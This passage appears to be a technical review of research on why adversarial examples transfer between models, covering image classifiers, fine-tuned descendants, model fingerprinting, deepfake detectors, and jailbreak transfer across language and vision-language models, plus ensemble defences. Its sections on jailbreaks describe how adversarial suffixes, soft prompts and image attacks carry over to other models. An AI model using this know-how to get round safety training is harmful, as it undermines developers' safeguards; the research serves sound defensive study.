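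*Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports transfer in the opposite direction, from defended to undefended networks. On CIFAR-10, examples built on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled an undefended VGG16 74.8% of the time, while examples built on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an undefended ResNet-50 only 18.3% of the time. On ImageNet, the figures were 50.3% and 26.9%. For these networks, transfer was lower across a change in training than across a change in architecture.

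That ordering may not hold for other attacks. Using an attack designed for transfer, Awad and colleagues found that adversarial examples from robust sources fooled standard networks slightly more often than those from standard sources. The 2020 experiment used a basic iterative attack with a budget of 32 brightness levels. With that budget, the attack fooled even the adversarially trained ResNet-50 more than 99% of the time.

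### Attacking a public model to fool its descendants

Many developers download a public pretrained model, the "teacher", and fine-tune it into a private "student". *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can use knowledge of the teacher to fool the student. The paper also described ways to identify a student's teacher, and reported highly effective attacks on students of widely used teachers.

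Inheritance is easiest to explain when the developer freezes the teacher's early layers and trains only a new final layer. The student's output for a photograph then depends only on the features that the frozen layers compute from it. If an attacker changes a photograph of one person until its features match those of a photograph of someone else, the student must give both photographs the same name. The attacker doesn't need to know the final layer or even the list of names. This guarantee weakens as the developer retrains more layers.

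*Poster* (2018) evaluates such an attack on a student network that was derived from the public network VGG-Face and recognises 65 celebrities with 98.55% accuracy. The attack doesn't require full access to the student or repeated queries that might make its owner suspicious. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes attacks that use only the victim's feature extractor, the part of the network before the final classifier. One version requires no information about the victim's classes, and the paper reports lowering the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by over 40%.

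These attacks show that access to a public ancestor can be enough to fool a private model, but they don't show how much the shared ancestry helps. Measuring this requires testing the same examples on models that don't share the ancestor, because some would fool those models too.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, come closer to such a comparison. They trained 60 detectors to tell real pictures of faces from manipulated ones, combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. Four of the sets each covered one type of manipulation (face swapping, reenactment, fully synthetic faces or face editing), and the fifth covered all four. They then used each detector in turn as the source for altering 2,000 manipulated images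 to pass as real, within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

They used AutoAttack, which combines several standard attacks, and CW-EOT, which slightly rotates, shifts and rescales the image at each step to find a perturbation that works on average across these changes. Both succeeded more than 99% of the time on the source detectors, but on other detectors the average success rate was only 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. The table shows how many percentage points higher the rate was when source and target shared one characteristic, with the other measured characteristics held fixed.

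| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight differences were statistically significant and large relative to the average success rates, so transfer between similar detectors can be much higher than the average, even when the average is low. The order depends on the attack, so no single ranking of how much two models share fits both columns.

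Mamede and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't erase the sensitivities a model acquires in pretraining. They cite Ban and Dong's *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) as earlier evidence that attacks on pretrained encoders can still work against models built on them.

The pretraining result is weaker evidence that models inherit vulnerabilities through their *weights*. The estimate averages 870 comparisons. In 750 of them, the source and target have different architectures, so they can't have started from the same weights and share only the pretraining images and task. Even if shared pretraining made a difference of 100 points in each of the other 120 comparisons, it would have to make an average difference of almost 9 points in these 750 to produce the overall CW-EOT average of 21.3. At least part of the CW-EOT effect must therefore come from learning the same things in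 pretraining. For AutoAttack, the 120 comparisons could in principle account for the whole effect.

To isolate the effect of inherited weights, one could fine-tune some detectors from one pretrained network and others from a second network, pretrained the same way but from different random weights. Mamede and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so their estimates don't show how much results vary between training runs.

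They also counted how often *at least one* perturbation fooled a detector when the attacker could use many sources and both attacks. This happened for 96.4% of images when any other detector could be a source, and for 64.5% when no source had the target's architecture or its full set of manipulated training images. The 64.5% doesn't require much sharing, because the stricter test still allows 60 or 80 attempts per image. If attempts succeeded independently and only 2% of the time, at least one of 60 would succeed for 70% of images, so an attacker who can test many examples on the target is dangerous even if each one rarely works.

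### Examples that only descendants share

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, studied inheritance in order to catch model theft. Someone who can query a commercial classifier can label images with its answers and train a copy on them. To identify a copy, the owner needs inputs that copies classify as the original does but independently trained models don't. The researchers searched for adversarial examples with this property and called them conferrable. (They call the copies "surrogates", a word that elsewhere usually means the attacker's source model.)

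For an altered image with a chosen wrong label, let T_copy be the share of copies that give this label and T_ind the share of independent models that do. The conferrability score is

$$\text{conferrability} = T_{\text{copy}}\,(1-T_{\text{ind}})$$

An example scores 1 if every copy and no independent model gives it the chosen label. It scores 0 if every model gives it that label, or if only the original does. The score is therefore higher for examples that use behaviour the original shares with its copies but not with independent models.

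The original model was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Lukas and colleagues trained 18 copies on its labels and 18 independent networks on the true labels. They combined all 36 into one function that approximates the score for each class, then changed each image in small steps to increase that score. The search also favored changes that moved the original away from its first prediction and kept the copies in agreement with the original.

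Scores were nearly perfect on the 36 networks used in the search, but they dropped on networks that the search had not used:

| Perturbation budget | Success on new copies | Success on new independent models | Conferrability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 42% | 0.49 |
| 0.15 | 98% | 75% | 0.24 |

Success here means the network gives the chosen wrong label. Even at the smaller budget, independent models gave that label 42% of the time, so most of these examples are not exclusive to one lineage. Lukas and colleagues think this is partly because the search often paired similar classes, such as cat and dog, which independent networks are also likely to confuse. Independent models trained on CINIC, a similar but larger dataset, gave the chosen label much less often.

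The effect of the perturbation budget is consistent with overshooting. A small perturbation crosses only decision boundaries close to the original model's, which belong mostly to its copies, while a larger one also crosses those of unrelated networks. The region of adversarial examples that fool the lineage therefore seems to overlap the region that fools unrelated networks and to extend slightly beyond it, mainly near the unperturbed image.

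The method worked well as a test for theft. At a budget of 0.025, well-trained copies gave the chosen label about 30 percentage points more often than independent models, and a threshold of 75% separated the two groups. Lukas and colleagues report a ROC AUC of 1.0 for distinguishing new copies from independent models. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model, so 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

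An earlier method, IPGuard, reached only 0.63. It uses examples that lie very close to the original model's decision boundary, and these worked on 17.6% of the copies and 16.3% of the independent models. Distillation therefore seems to pass on broad tendencies but not the exact position of the boundary near each image.

The conferrable examples still identified the copy after attempts to remove them, such as fine-tuning the last layer or the whole network. They also worked on copies with different architectures, including DenseNet and VGG, and on copies trained with true labels for up to half of the images.

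Multi-step adversarial training was the most effective way to remove them. A copy trained this way from scratch gave the chosen label only 15% of the time at a perturbation budget of 0.025, even though it was trained on the original's labels. Starting the copy from a network pretrained on small ImageNet images also removed them, but only if the thief had CIFAR-10 images. That copy exceeded 80% accuracy after one pass through the data, and Lukas and colleagues suggest it needed too few updates to acquire the original's vulnerabilities. A distilled model may therefore inherit fewer vulnerabilities when it can already do most of the task before distillation.

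### Pruned and quantised copies

Compression changes a model's weights directly. In a linear model, the gradient equals the weights, so we can estimate how closely the old and new gradients should align. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, deleting the 70% closest to zero leaves a cosine of 0.89 between the two gradients. Deleting 80% leaves 0.81, and deleting 90% leaves 0.66.

Quantisation should matter even less. Rounding the weights to 256 evenly spaced values (8 bits) between −4 and +4 standard deviations keeps the cosine above 0.999, and with 16 values (4 bits) it is still about 0.99. To cross a digit network's boundary at distance 1.64, a step of length 5 needs a cosine of only 0.33. In a deep network, each layer's rounding errors feed into the next, so the alignment could be lower, especially with 4 bits.

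The pruning experiments by Lukas and colleagues are consistent with this prediction. After they deleted 70% or 80% of the original's weights, the pruned copy still gave the chosen labels on at least 75% of the examples, the threshold for the test to identify a copy at a budget of 0.025. Heavier pruning reduced the success rate more, but it also damaged the model. Deleting 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 83.4%, below the minimum the researchers had set for a useful copy. These examples were designed to be conferrable, so ordinary adversarial examples might survive pruning less well.

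### Fooling one model and sparing another

If models in a lineage share vulnerabilities that others lack, a copy of a model should also help an attacker who wants to *avoid* fooling that model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this with an attack that raises the loss of the models it should fool and lowers that of the models it should spare:

$$L^* = \sum_{\text{fool}}\lambda_i L_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{spare}}\lambda_j L_j$$

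The weights λ set the importance of each model. In the experiments below, the attack fooled a ResNet-50 but was designed not to fool a VGG16. The figures show how often it fooled the VGG16 anyway, depending on what the attacker had available.

| Model used to represent the VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attack) | 74.8% | 50.3% |
| The VGG16 itself | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| A retrained VGG16 | 5.8% | 26.3% |
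| VGG11 and VGG19 | 20.0% | 32.9% |

In every row, the attack fooled the ResNet-50 more than 99% of the time. The retrained VGG16 was a descendant because the researchers made it by resetting the last layer of an already trained network and training it for another 100 epochs (passes through the data).

On CIFAR-10, the descendant was almost as useful as the original and much more useful than the two relatives. On ImageNet, the descendant removed only about half of the unwanted errors, not much better than the relatives. After that much further training, it may have retained little of what distinguished the original from other VGG networks on ImageNet.

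Perturbations also contain information about which models they will fool. Wang and colleagues built examples on one network and trained a classifier to predict whether each perturbation would fool both, neither or only one of two other networks. Using a separate classifier for each image class, they reached 91–92% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. This would be hard to achieve if all perturbations relied on the same mixture of shared and model-specific vulnerabilities.

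### Many descendants make a better source

In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) used further-trained copies of one network to fool networks not descended from it. They took a trained ResNet-50 and trained it for another 5 to 10 epochs at a high, constant learning rate, saving a copy four times per epoch. Each step of their attack follows the gradient of a different copy. They tested the attack on ImageNet photographs that all the target networks classified correctly.

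| Target | One source network | Copies with random noise in the weights | Further-trained copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separately trained ResNet-50 | 45.3% | 60.6% | 95.4% |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5% | 22.9% | 69.3% |
| VGG19 | 16.6% | 22.7% | 67.8% |
| Inception v3 | 5.3% | 6.6% | 25.3% |

This seems at first to contradict the idea that descendants inherit their ancestor's private vulnerabilities. Attacking many copies together can cancel only the differences between their gradients, so if every copy had kept the whole private part of the original gradient, attacking all of them would work no better than attacking one.

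If the common part makes up 2% of the gradient's squared length, two unrelated networks have a gradient alignment of 0.02. In that case, averaging the gradients of 40 copies that kept none of their ancestor's private part would raise the alignment with an unrelated network to about 0.095. If the copies had kept half of the private part's squared length, the alignment would rise to only about 0.028. The large gains in the table therefore suggest that the further training replaced much of the private part. That training used half the original training's initial learning rate, which was enough to move the network out of the region where it had first settled, so gentler fine-tuning should replace less of the private part.

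Gubri and colleagues give a different explanation, which may be compatible with this one. An attack on a single network often ends at a narrow peak in that network's loss, so a small mismatch between the source's loss and the target's is enough to make the adversarial example fail on the target. Attacks on the copies ended on broader peaks, where examples remain effective despite a mismatch. The average loss surface of the copies also closely matched that of the separately trained ResNet-50.

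Their paper also describes a "subspace" related to transfer, but it is a space of weights, spanned by the differences between the copies and their average. Adding the differences from one training run to the average weights from another produced a better source than adding random changes did, by 8.6 percentage points on average. Useful variations in the weights seem to carry over between separately trained networks, but this doesn't measure how many directions their adversarial examples share in image space.

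### What changes for each input after an update?

The tests so far have mostly tried old examples on new models, but an owner also needs to know whether an attacker could build new examples that fool the updated model. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) tested this for seven published robust CIFAR-10 models in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. They attacked each model separately on 2,000 test images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and counted an image as vulnerable for a model if the attack on that model succeeded.

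Replacing a model with a more robust one made roughly 2% to 6% of all images newly vulnerable. In the replacement with the highest rate, 6.3% of images became vulnerable, but the total share of vulnerable images fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, so 7.2% must have become safe.

The other 34.35% were vulnerable before and after, about five-sixths of the images on which the first attack had worked. If vulnerability in one model were unrelated to vulnerability in the other, only about two-fifths of those images would have remained vulnerable. So many of the same images are vulnerable in both models, although the perturbations that work may differ. Some of those images probably lie close to the decision boundary of any model.

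Fine-tuning can also greatly reduce the ancestor's robustness. Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned one robust model for 12 epochs without adversarial examples, while encouraging it to preserve an older model's correct answers. Its error on ordinary images fell from 12.9% to 5.4%, but the share of vulnerable images rose from 40.7% to 84.1%. For the most robust of the seven models, the same fine-tuning raised that share only from 36.7% to between 41% and 43%.

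The researchers then tried to keep the new model robust on the images where the old one had resisted attack. Their method trains on adversarial examples and penalises the new model for departing from the old one's outputs on those images. Across ten updates, an average of 4.7% of images became newly vulnerable, compared with 4.9% when they replaced the old model without using the method, and the method did worse in three of the ten. It was better at preventing new errors on ordinary images.

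Replacing a model is therefore most useful against an attacker who has old examples and can't make new ones. Retraining from new initial weights should disable the examples that depended on the old weights, and strong adversarial training should disable many of the rest. Fine-tuning or compressing the old model is much less reliable. After any of these changes, an attacker can still target the new model directly, and may not need access to the new model's weights if it was derived from a public one.

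## Do language and vision-language models share adversarial inputs?

Chatbots answer in free text, so an attacker has no single correct label to change. Most attacks on them aim for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to help with a harmful request its developers trained it to refuse. In 2023, Zou and co-authors found strings of nonsense text that jailbroke an open model and worked on several commercial ones. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tried the same with images on models that accept both images and text, and found almost no transfer between models (*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, 2024).

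In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) think the difference depends on where an attack acts. An attack in *data space* changes the input, which every model receives in the same form. An attack in *representation space* changes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Each model learns its own coordinates for these numbers, so a change that misleads one model may not mislead another. All the attacks described so far were in data space.

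### Why identical networks can fail to share an attack

Suppose a network turns an input x into H hidden values, φ(x), and then combines them into a score using weights w. A second network stores the same information in different coordinates, related to the first by an invertible matrix Q:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x),\qquad \tilde f(x)=\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x),\qquad \tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w$$

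Q and its inverse cancel, so each input, altered or not, gets the same score from both networks. A data-space attack on one network therefore has the same effect on the other.

A representation-space attack instead adds a vector δ to the hidden values. This changes the first network's score by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), which are usually different.

For example, suppose the first network computes the hidden values (0.2, 0.7) for some input and uses only the first, so its score is 0.2. The second network stores the same values in the opposite order, (0.7, 0.2), and uses only the second, so its score is also 0.2. Subtracting 0.3 from the first hidden value lowers the first network's score to −0.1 and changes its answer. The same subtraction leaves the second network's score at 0.2, because that network doesn't use its first hidden value.

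How often would such an attack transfer by luck? Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection. The strongest attack of length ε on the first network points along w and changes the score by ε‖w‖. The effect on the second network, as a fraction of that, is

$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}=\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. Since Qw is as long as w and equally likely to point in any direction, R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in H dimensions. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so R has the usual standard deviation for random directions, 1/√H. For large H, it nearly follows a bell curve, whose average absolute value is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, which gives

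$$\mathbb{E}\,|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With H = 1,024, this is √(2/3,217), or about 0.025. The attack changes the second network's score by only 2.5% as much as the first's, on average, and half the time it pushes the score the wrong way. The chance that |R| reaches even 0.2 is less than three in a billion. (A heading in the paper describes the average effect as falling "exponentially" with H, but the formula shows that quadrupling H only halves it. What falls exponentially is the chance of exceeding a fixed value such as 0.2.)

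A small R doesn't by itself rule out transfer. The gradients of Liu and colleagues' ImageNet networks were just as weakly aligned, but the alignment was consistently positive, so a longer step improved transfer. With random coordinates, R is negative as often as positive, so a longer step hurts transfer as much as it helps.

The calculation assumes that the two networks compute the same function and have unrelated coordinates. It shows that hidden-layer attacks can fail to transfer even under the best conditions. But it can't explain why input attacks transfer between real networks, which do not compute the same function. Nakkiran's examples were also input attacks, and they fooled one ResNet-18 but not others.

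### Ten networks with different random seeds

To test the idea on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, changing only the random seed. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would cause all of them to be classified as another chosen class. They optimised it against one, three, five or seven networks, then tested it on networks they had not attacked. They added the perturbation to the pixels for attacks in data space, and to the activations at one of four depths for attacks in representation space.

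Pixel perturbations produced the chosen label on new networks about as often as on the attacked ones, or slightly less often. Hidden-layer perturbations also worked on the attacked networks but did much worse on new ones. Perturbations at the earliest layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations have not diverged much at that layer.

One likely reason for the failures is that training can put any feature in any channel of a layer. A channel that responds to fur in one network might respond to blue sky in another, even if both detect fur and sky equally well. Attacking more networks at once didn't noticeably improve transfer, which is good evidence that their hidden layers had few useful directions in common, since attacking seven networks together should have favoured any shared directions.

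The pixel result is less informative because the perturbation budgets were large, ranging from 0.25 to 1.0 in the ℓ∞ norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget is about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and the largest is enough to replace the whole picture. Some of the perturbations may have transferred because they contained a recognizable image of the target class, which would fool a person too.

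### Soft prompts and text

A language model first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. For their representation-space attack, Gupta and colleagues used a "soft prompt", which is 80 made-up embeddings placed before those of the request. The made-up embeddings need not match any real words, so nobody could type them.

The researchers attacked eight Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with soft prompts, five times each, and tried each prompt on the other models with embeddings of the same size. A language model graded how harmful and helpful the answers were. The soft prompts overwhelmingly failed on the other models. They were also unreliable on the models they were made for, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. For comparison, they cite a rise of around 24% in this kind of score when Zou and co-authors used text made on an open model to attack GPT-3.5,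 GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2.

In a separate experiment without images, Gupta and colleagues made text attacks on pairs of vision-language models and tested each attack on the other 14. Even for a single attack, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the new models. Success rates tended to be higher when the source and target used the same language model, while a shared image encoder made little or no difference. Several of the 16 models were built on the same language model as another, so some of this transfer is inherited and doesn't show that independently trained models share adversarial inputs.

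Soft prompts did transfer between versions of the same model. The researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets, for up to 800 steps each, and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 models including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on the other versions as on the one they were made for. The table compares these versions with the independently developed models, using two measures of how similar their activations were on the same text.

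| Models compared | Average cosine | CKA | Transfer of soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of one model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | consistent |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 | rare |

CKA, or centred kernel alignment, measures how closely two models agree on which inputs are similar to each other, regardless of the coordinates they use. If Q is a rotation, the two networks in the mathematical example have a CKA of exactly 1, yet a hidden-layer attack on one will usually fail on the other. Gupta and colleagues treat both CKA and the cosine as signs of geometric alignment, but only the cosine tests the condition their mathematics requires. That fits the table, where some independent pairs have a CKA as high as 0.99 but none has a cosine above 0.05.

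### Images and the projector

Schaeffer and colleagues worked with more than 40 vision-language models, optimising images against 30 of them individually and against three groups of eight. Each image was meant to make a model comply with any harmful request, and each succeeded on every model it was optimised against. None worked on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or language model with an attacked model.

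Jailbreaking eight models with one image took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, so the regions of images that jailbreak different models overlap, but the overlap needn't come from anything the models have in common. In the linear picture, suppose that eight models have mutually perpendicular gradients and boundaries at equal distances. The sum of the gradients has a cosine of 1/√8, or about 0.35, with each gradient, so moving an input along the sum crosses all eight boundaries at 2.8 times the distance needed to cross one. The same movement makes no progress towards the boundary of a ninth model whose gradient is perpendicular to the other eight.

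To find easier cases, the researchers tried targets that had started from the same weights as the attacked model. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

| Target | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | not given | about 87.5% |
| Same starting weights, extra training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| The attacked model after two more passes through its data | about 30% | about 40% |

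A fourth, more surprising case involves the projector, the small network that connects the image encoder to the language model. Developers can train the projector and the language model together, or train the projector alone first. An image made to attack a model trained the first way failed completely on a model that started from the same weights but was trained the second way. Attacking eight close relatives of this second model together also failed to produce an image that worked on it, although the same method came close to the maximum score on the other targets.

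Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this result. They compared how vision-language models represented the same 100 CIFAR-10 images. No two models had similar representations just after the projector, but by the last layer, models built on the same language model represented the images very similarly. When they attacked the projector's output instead of the image, the attacks transferred. Image attacks therefore seem to stop transferring at the projector.

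This helps to explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer, but it doesn't fit well with the distinction between data space and representation space. Changing an image's pixels is an attack in data space by the original definition, because every vision-language model receives the image as input, yet this attack failed to transfer. Changing the projector's output did transfer, even though it is an attack in representation space. Gupta and colleagues reply that text is the real data for these models and that images act more like changes to their activations. But an image classifier also turns pixels into learned features before classifying the image, and pixel attacks transfer between classifiers. A better predictor of transfer may be how similarly two models process the input or activations from the point where they are altered.

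Transfer may also depend on the attack's goal. Image perturbations did transfer between models in the LLaVA experiments with robust image encoders, where an attack only had to cause a wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues list other studies in which images transferred, and note that those attacks changed the picture's meaning, aimed only to produce toxic text, or targeted a single request. They say it is unclear which of these differences is decisive.

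In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report that image jailbreaks can also transfer strongly across models, using images that work for many requests. They agree that earlier attacks transfer poorly, but attribute this to overfitting to the source model, and say that a smoother loss was crucial to their results. This resembles Gubri and colleagues' account of narrow loss peaks in image classifiers. If the result holds up, the 2024 failures were at least partly due to the attack method, and vision-language models share more adversarial inputs than those experiments could detect.

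### Does similarity predict transfer?

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each pair of models, it used ROC AUC to measure how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. It measured the pair's similarity by finding the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in both models' representations and counting how many neighbours the models shared.

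No pair with very similar representations had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs transferred well. Similarity therefore seems sufficient but not necessary for transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Many of these strategies work through meaning, for example by asking the model to play a role or by translating the request. The same role-play prompt can work on two models because both can interpret it, even if they share nothing like an adversarial direction. ROC AUC measures only how well one model's results rank the prompts for another, so a high value doesn't mean that most of the prompts transferred.

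Angell and colleagues then trained one model (the student) on another's (the teacher's) answers to harmless prompts, in three pairs from different families. Similarity rose in every pair, with the largest increase from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that worked on the student became more effective on the teacher. This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changed similarity directly. Showing that similarity to this particular teacher caused the improvement would also require a comparison with a student trained on a different model's answers.

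*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found a less consistent pattern for nonsense text. CKA on harmful prompts correlated with transfer at +0.91 among models of the same family, but at −0.34 between families. Three other measures of similarity gave the same signs, with correlations between families from −0.30 to −0.69. Similarity within a family may partly be a proxy for shared training data or a common ancestor, and the negative correlations contradict the simple claim that more similar models share more jailbreaks.

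Whether an attack transfers appears to depend heavily on how vulnerable the target is. Attacks built on other models succeeded 34% of the time on Mistral-7B but only 1% to 6% of the time on Llama-3, Vicuna, Qwen-1.5 and Phi-3. Attacks built directly on the target succeeded 77% of the time on Mistral and 1% to 5% of the time on the other four. On Vicuna, attacks built on other models succeeded about as often (6%) as attacks built on Vicuna itself (5%). Transfer to these four models is therefore low mostly because this kind of attack rarely works on them.

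Adversarial text often transfers better in one direction between two models than in the other, which a measure of similarity can't capture because it is the same in both directions. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that nonsense text made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than text made on Qwen worked on Llama. They describe Llama as the more thoroughly safety-trained of the two, so text that overcomes its training may also be strong enough to overcome Qwen's.

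Ball and colleagues also studied how successful text changes a model's activations. Each model has a "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. In three of the four models they studied, how far the text pushed activations against this direction best predicted whether text made for one request would work on another. Together with two related measures, it explained between 19% and 69% of the variation in success within a model. The three measures explained 35% of the variation when text was transferred from Llama to Qwen and 4% from Qwen to Llama, probably because so few attacks from Qwen to Llama succeeded.

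This suggests how adversarial text can transfer between models whose internal coordinates are unrelated. Each model has its own refusal direction, and the same words can push activations against that direction in each model. A soft prompt consists of vectors in one model's embedding space instead of words, so there is no reason to expect a second model to respond to it in the same way.

### No count of shared directions

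No one appears to have counted the adversarial directions that two language or vision-language models share, as Tramèr and colleagues did for MNIST. The closest result is in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), which reports cones of up to five dimensions in the activations of every model tested. Perpendicular directions span each cone, and any positive mixture of them controls whether the model refuses. These cones are much like the one GAAS measures, but each lies in a single model's representation space, so they don't show how many directions a second model shares.

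Other work also finds more than one direction inside a single model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a refusal direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, although several pairs were nearly perpendicular. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found a similar range of cosines between the activation changes caused by different types of jailbreak. Computing cosines between directions from different models would reveal little, because two models could represent refusal in the same way and still have perpendicular directions for it.

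Wertheizer and colleagues describe a "shared representational direction" behind transfer, but they infer it from behaviour. Part of their evidence is that, on Mistral, text made for one request worked on unrelated requests 51.3% of the time. That suggests a common weakness across requests in one model, but doesn't establish that a second model has it.

Adversarial directions are easier to count in images than in text, because pixels can be changed in steps of a fixed length at right angles to one another and words can't. A researcher could run GAAS on the pixels of one vision-language model, keep the perturbations perpendicular after clipping, and test each one on a second model. Attacks that aim only for a wrong answer would be the natural starting point because their perturbations have already transferred between some of these models.

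## Can a model be trained to stay outside the shared region?

An accurate model that a white-box attack can fool, but that resists examples made on other models, would show that accurate models can avoid sharing adversarial directions. The two-pixel model whose gradient was perpendicular to the source model's is a toy example. The XOR dataset produced a similar result with digits, but only by using an artificial signal. Several defences try to achieve the same on ordinary photographs by changing how models are trained.

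### Training on other models' adversarial examples

A network trained on one-step adversarial examples made from its own gradient can learn to mask that gradient instead of becoming robust. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reduces this problem by taking some of the examples from other fixed, already trained networks. The new network can't weaken those examples, so it has to learn to classify them correctly. The method depends on overlap between the networks' adversarial subspaces, because examples that never fooled the new network would teach it very little.

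The researchers replaced half of the images in each training batch with one-step adversarial examples, made on either the network being trained or one of the fixed networks. They tested with attacks built separately and together on three other networks not used in training. The last column gives the error under the most damaging of these 20 attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/256.

| ImageNet network | Source of adversarial training examples | Error on ordinary images | Error under worst transfer attack |
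|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Itself | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself and two fixed networks | 20.2% | 27.0% |

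In the last row, the worst transfer attack added only 6.8 points to the ordinary error rate, but white-box attacks still worked. A one-step attack that first moves the image a little at random caused a 64.8% error rate on the Inception v3 trained only on its own adversarial examples, and the paper reports similar rates for the networks that also trained on examples from other networks. Many misclassified images therefore remained close to the original photographs, but attacks built on the outside networks seldom found them.

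Adding a third fixed network hardly helped Inception v3, which suggests that the variety of sources matters less than whether the network being trained can influence them. But all the outside networks were standard convolutional ones, so the test didn't cover attacks from transformers or robust models.

The paper also reports a GAAS search on the Inception v3 trained with two fixed networks, which found large sets of adversarial directions near only a small fraction of images. Some gradient masking remained, so the search may have missed directions. A one-step attack on this network achieved about 13% of a multi-step attack's loss, compared with 19% on the undefended network and 7% on the one trained only on its own adversarial examples.

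### Networks that fail on different examples

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, tried to remove the overlap within an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs they average. Suppose the ensemble contains networks i and j, and the training set contains a ship and a frog. DVERGE alters the ship slightly until one of network j's hidden layers responds much as it does to the frog. It then trains network i to go on calling the altered picture a ship. With x_s for the ship, y_s for its label, x for the frog and h_j for the hidden layer, the two steps are

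$$x'_j=\arg\min_{\lVert z-x_s\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert h_j(z)-h_j(x)\rVert_2^2,\qquad \min_{f_i}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{j\ne i}J_i(x'_j,\,y_s)$$

The networks take turns training, so each one keeps adjusting to the current weaknesses of the others. Yang and colleagues first considered maximising network i's loss on the label "frog", but that loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge. Minimising its loss on the correct label instead avoids this problem.

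In ordinary adversarial training, a network trains on examples made using itself, which pushes it to stop relying on any fragile patterns. DVERGE trains each network only on examples made using the other networks, so each can still rely on fragile patterns that the others don't use.

Yang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 this way. Among images that all three networks classified correctly before the attack, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one network also fooled another, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. With ADP, an earlier method that diversifies the networks' scores for wrong classes, 60% to 70% transferred.

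This is strong evidence that networks with the same design and training images don't have to share adversarial examples. Each of the three networks was still open to white-box attack. They were not trained independently, though, since each learned from the others' weaknesses, so the result doesn't show what usually happens when networks are.

Yang and colleagues also say they aimed to diversify the vulnerabilities, not eliminate them, and that attacks with larger budgets can still exploit them. Combining their method with adversarial training gave the ensemble better accuracy on ordinary images and more resistance to transferred examples than adversarial training alone, but less resistance to large white-box perturbations. They attribute this to limited capacity, since a network that learns more robust patterns has less room for varied fragile ones.

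### Why perpendicular gradients gave little protection

A simpler idea is to train the networks so that their gradients point in different directions, as Kariyappa and Qureshi did. When Yang and colleagues tested that method, more than 80% of adversarial examples still transferred between two of the three networks.

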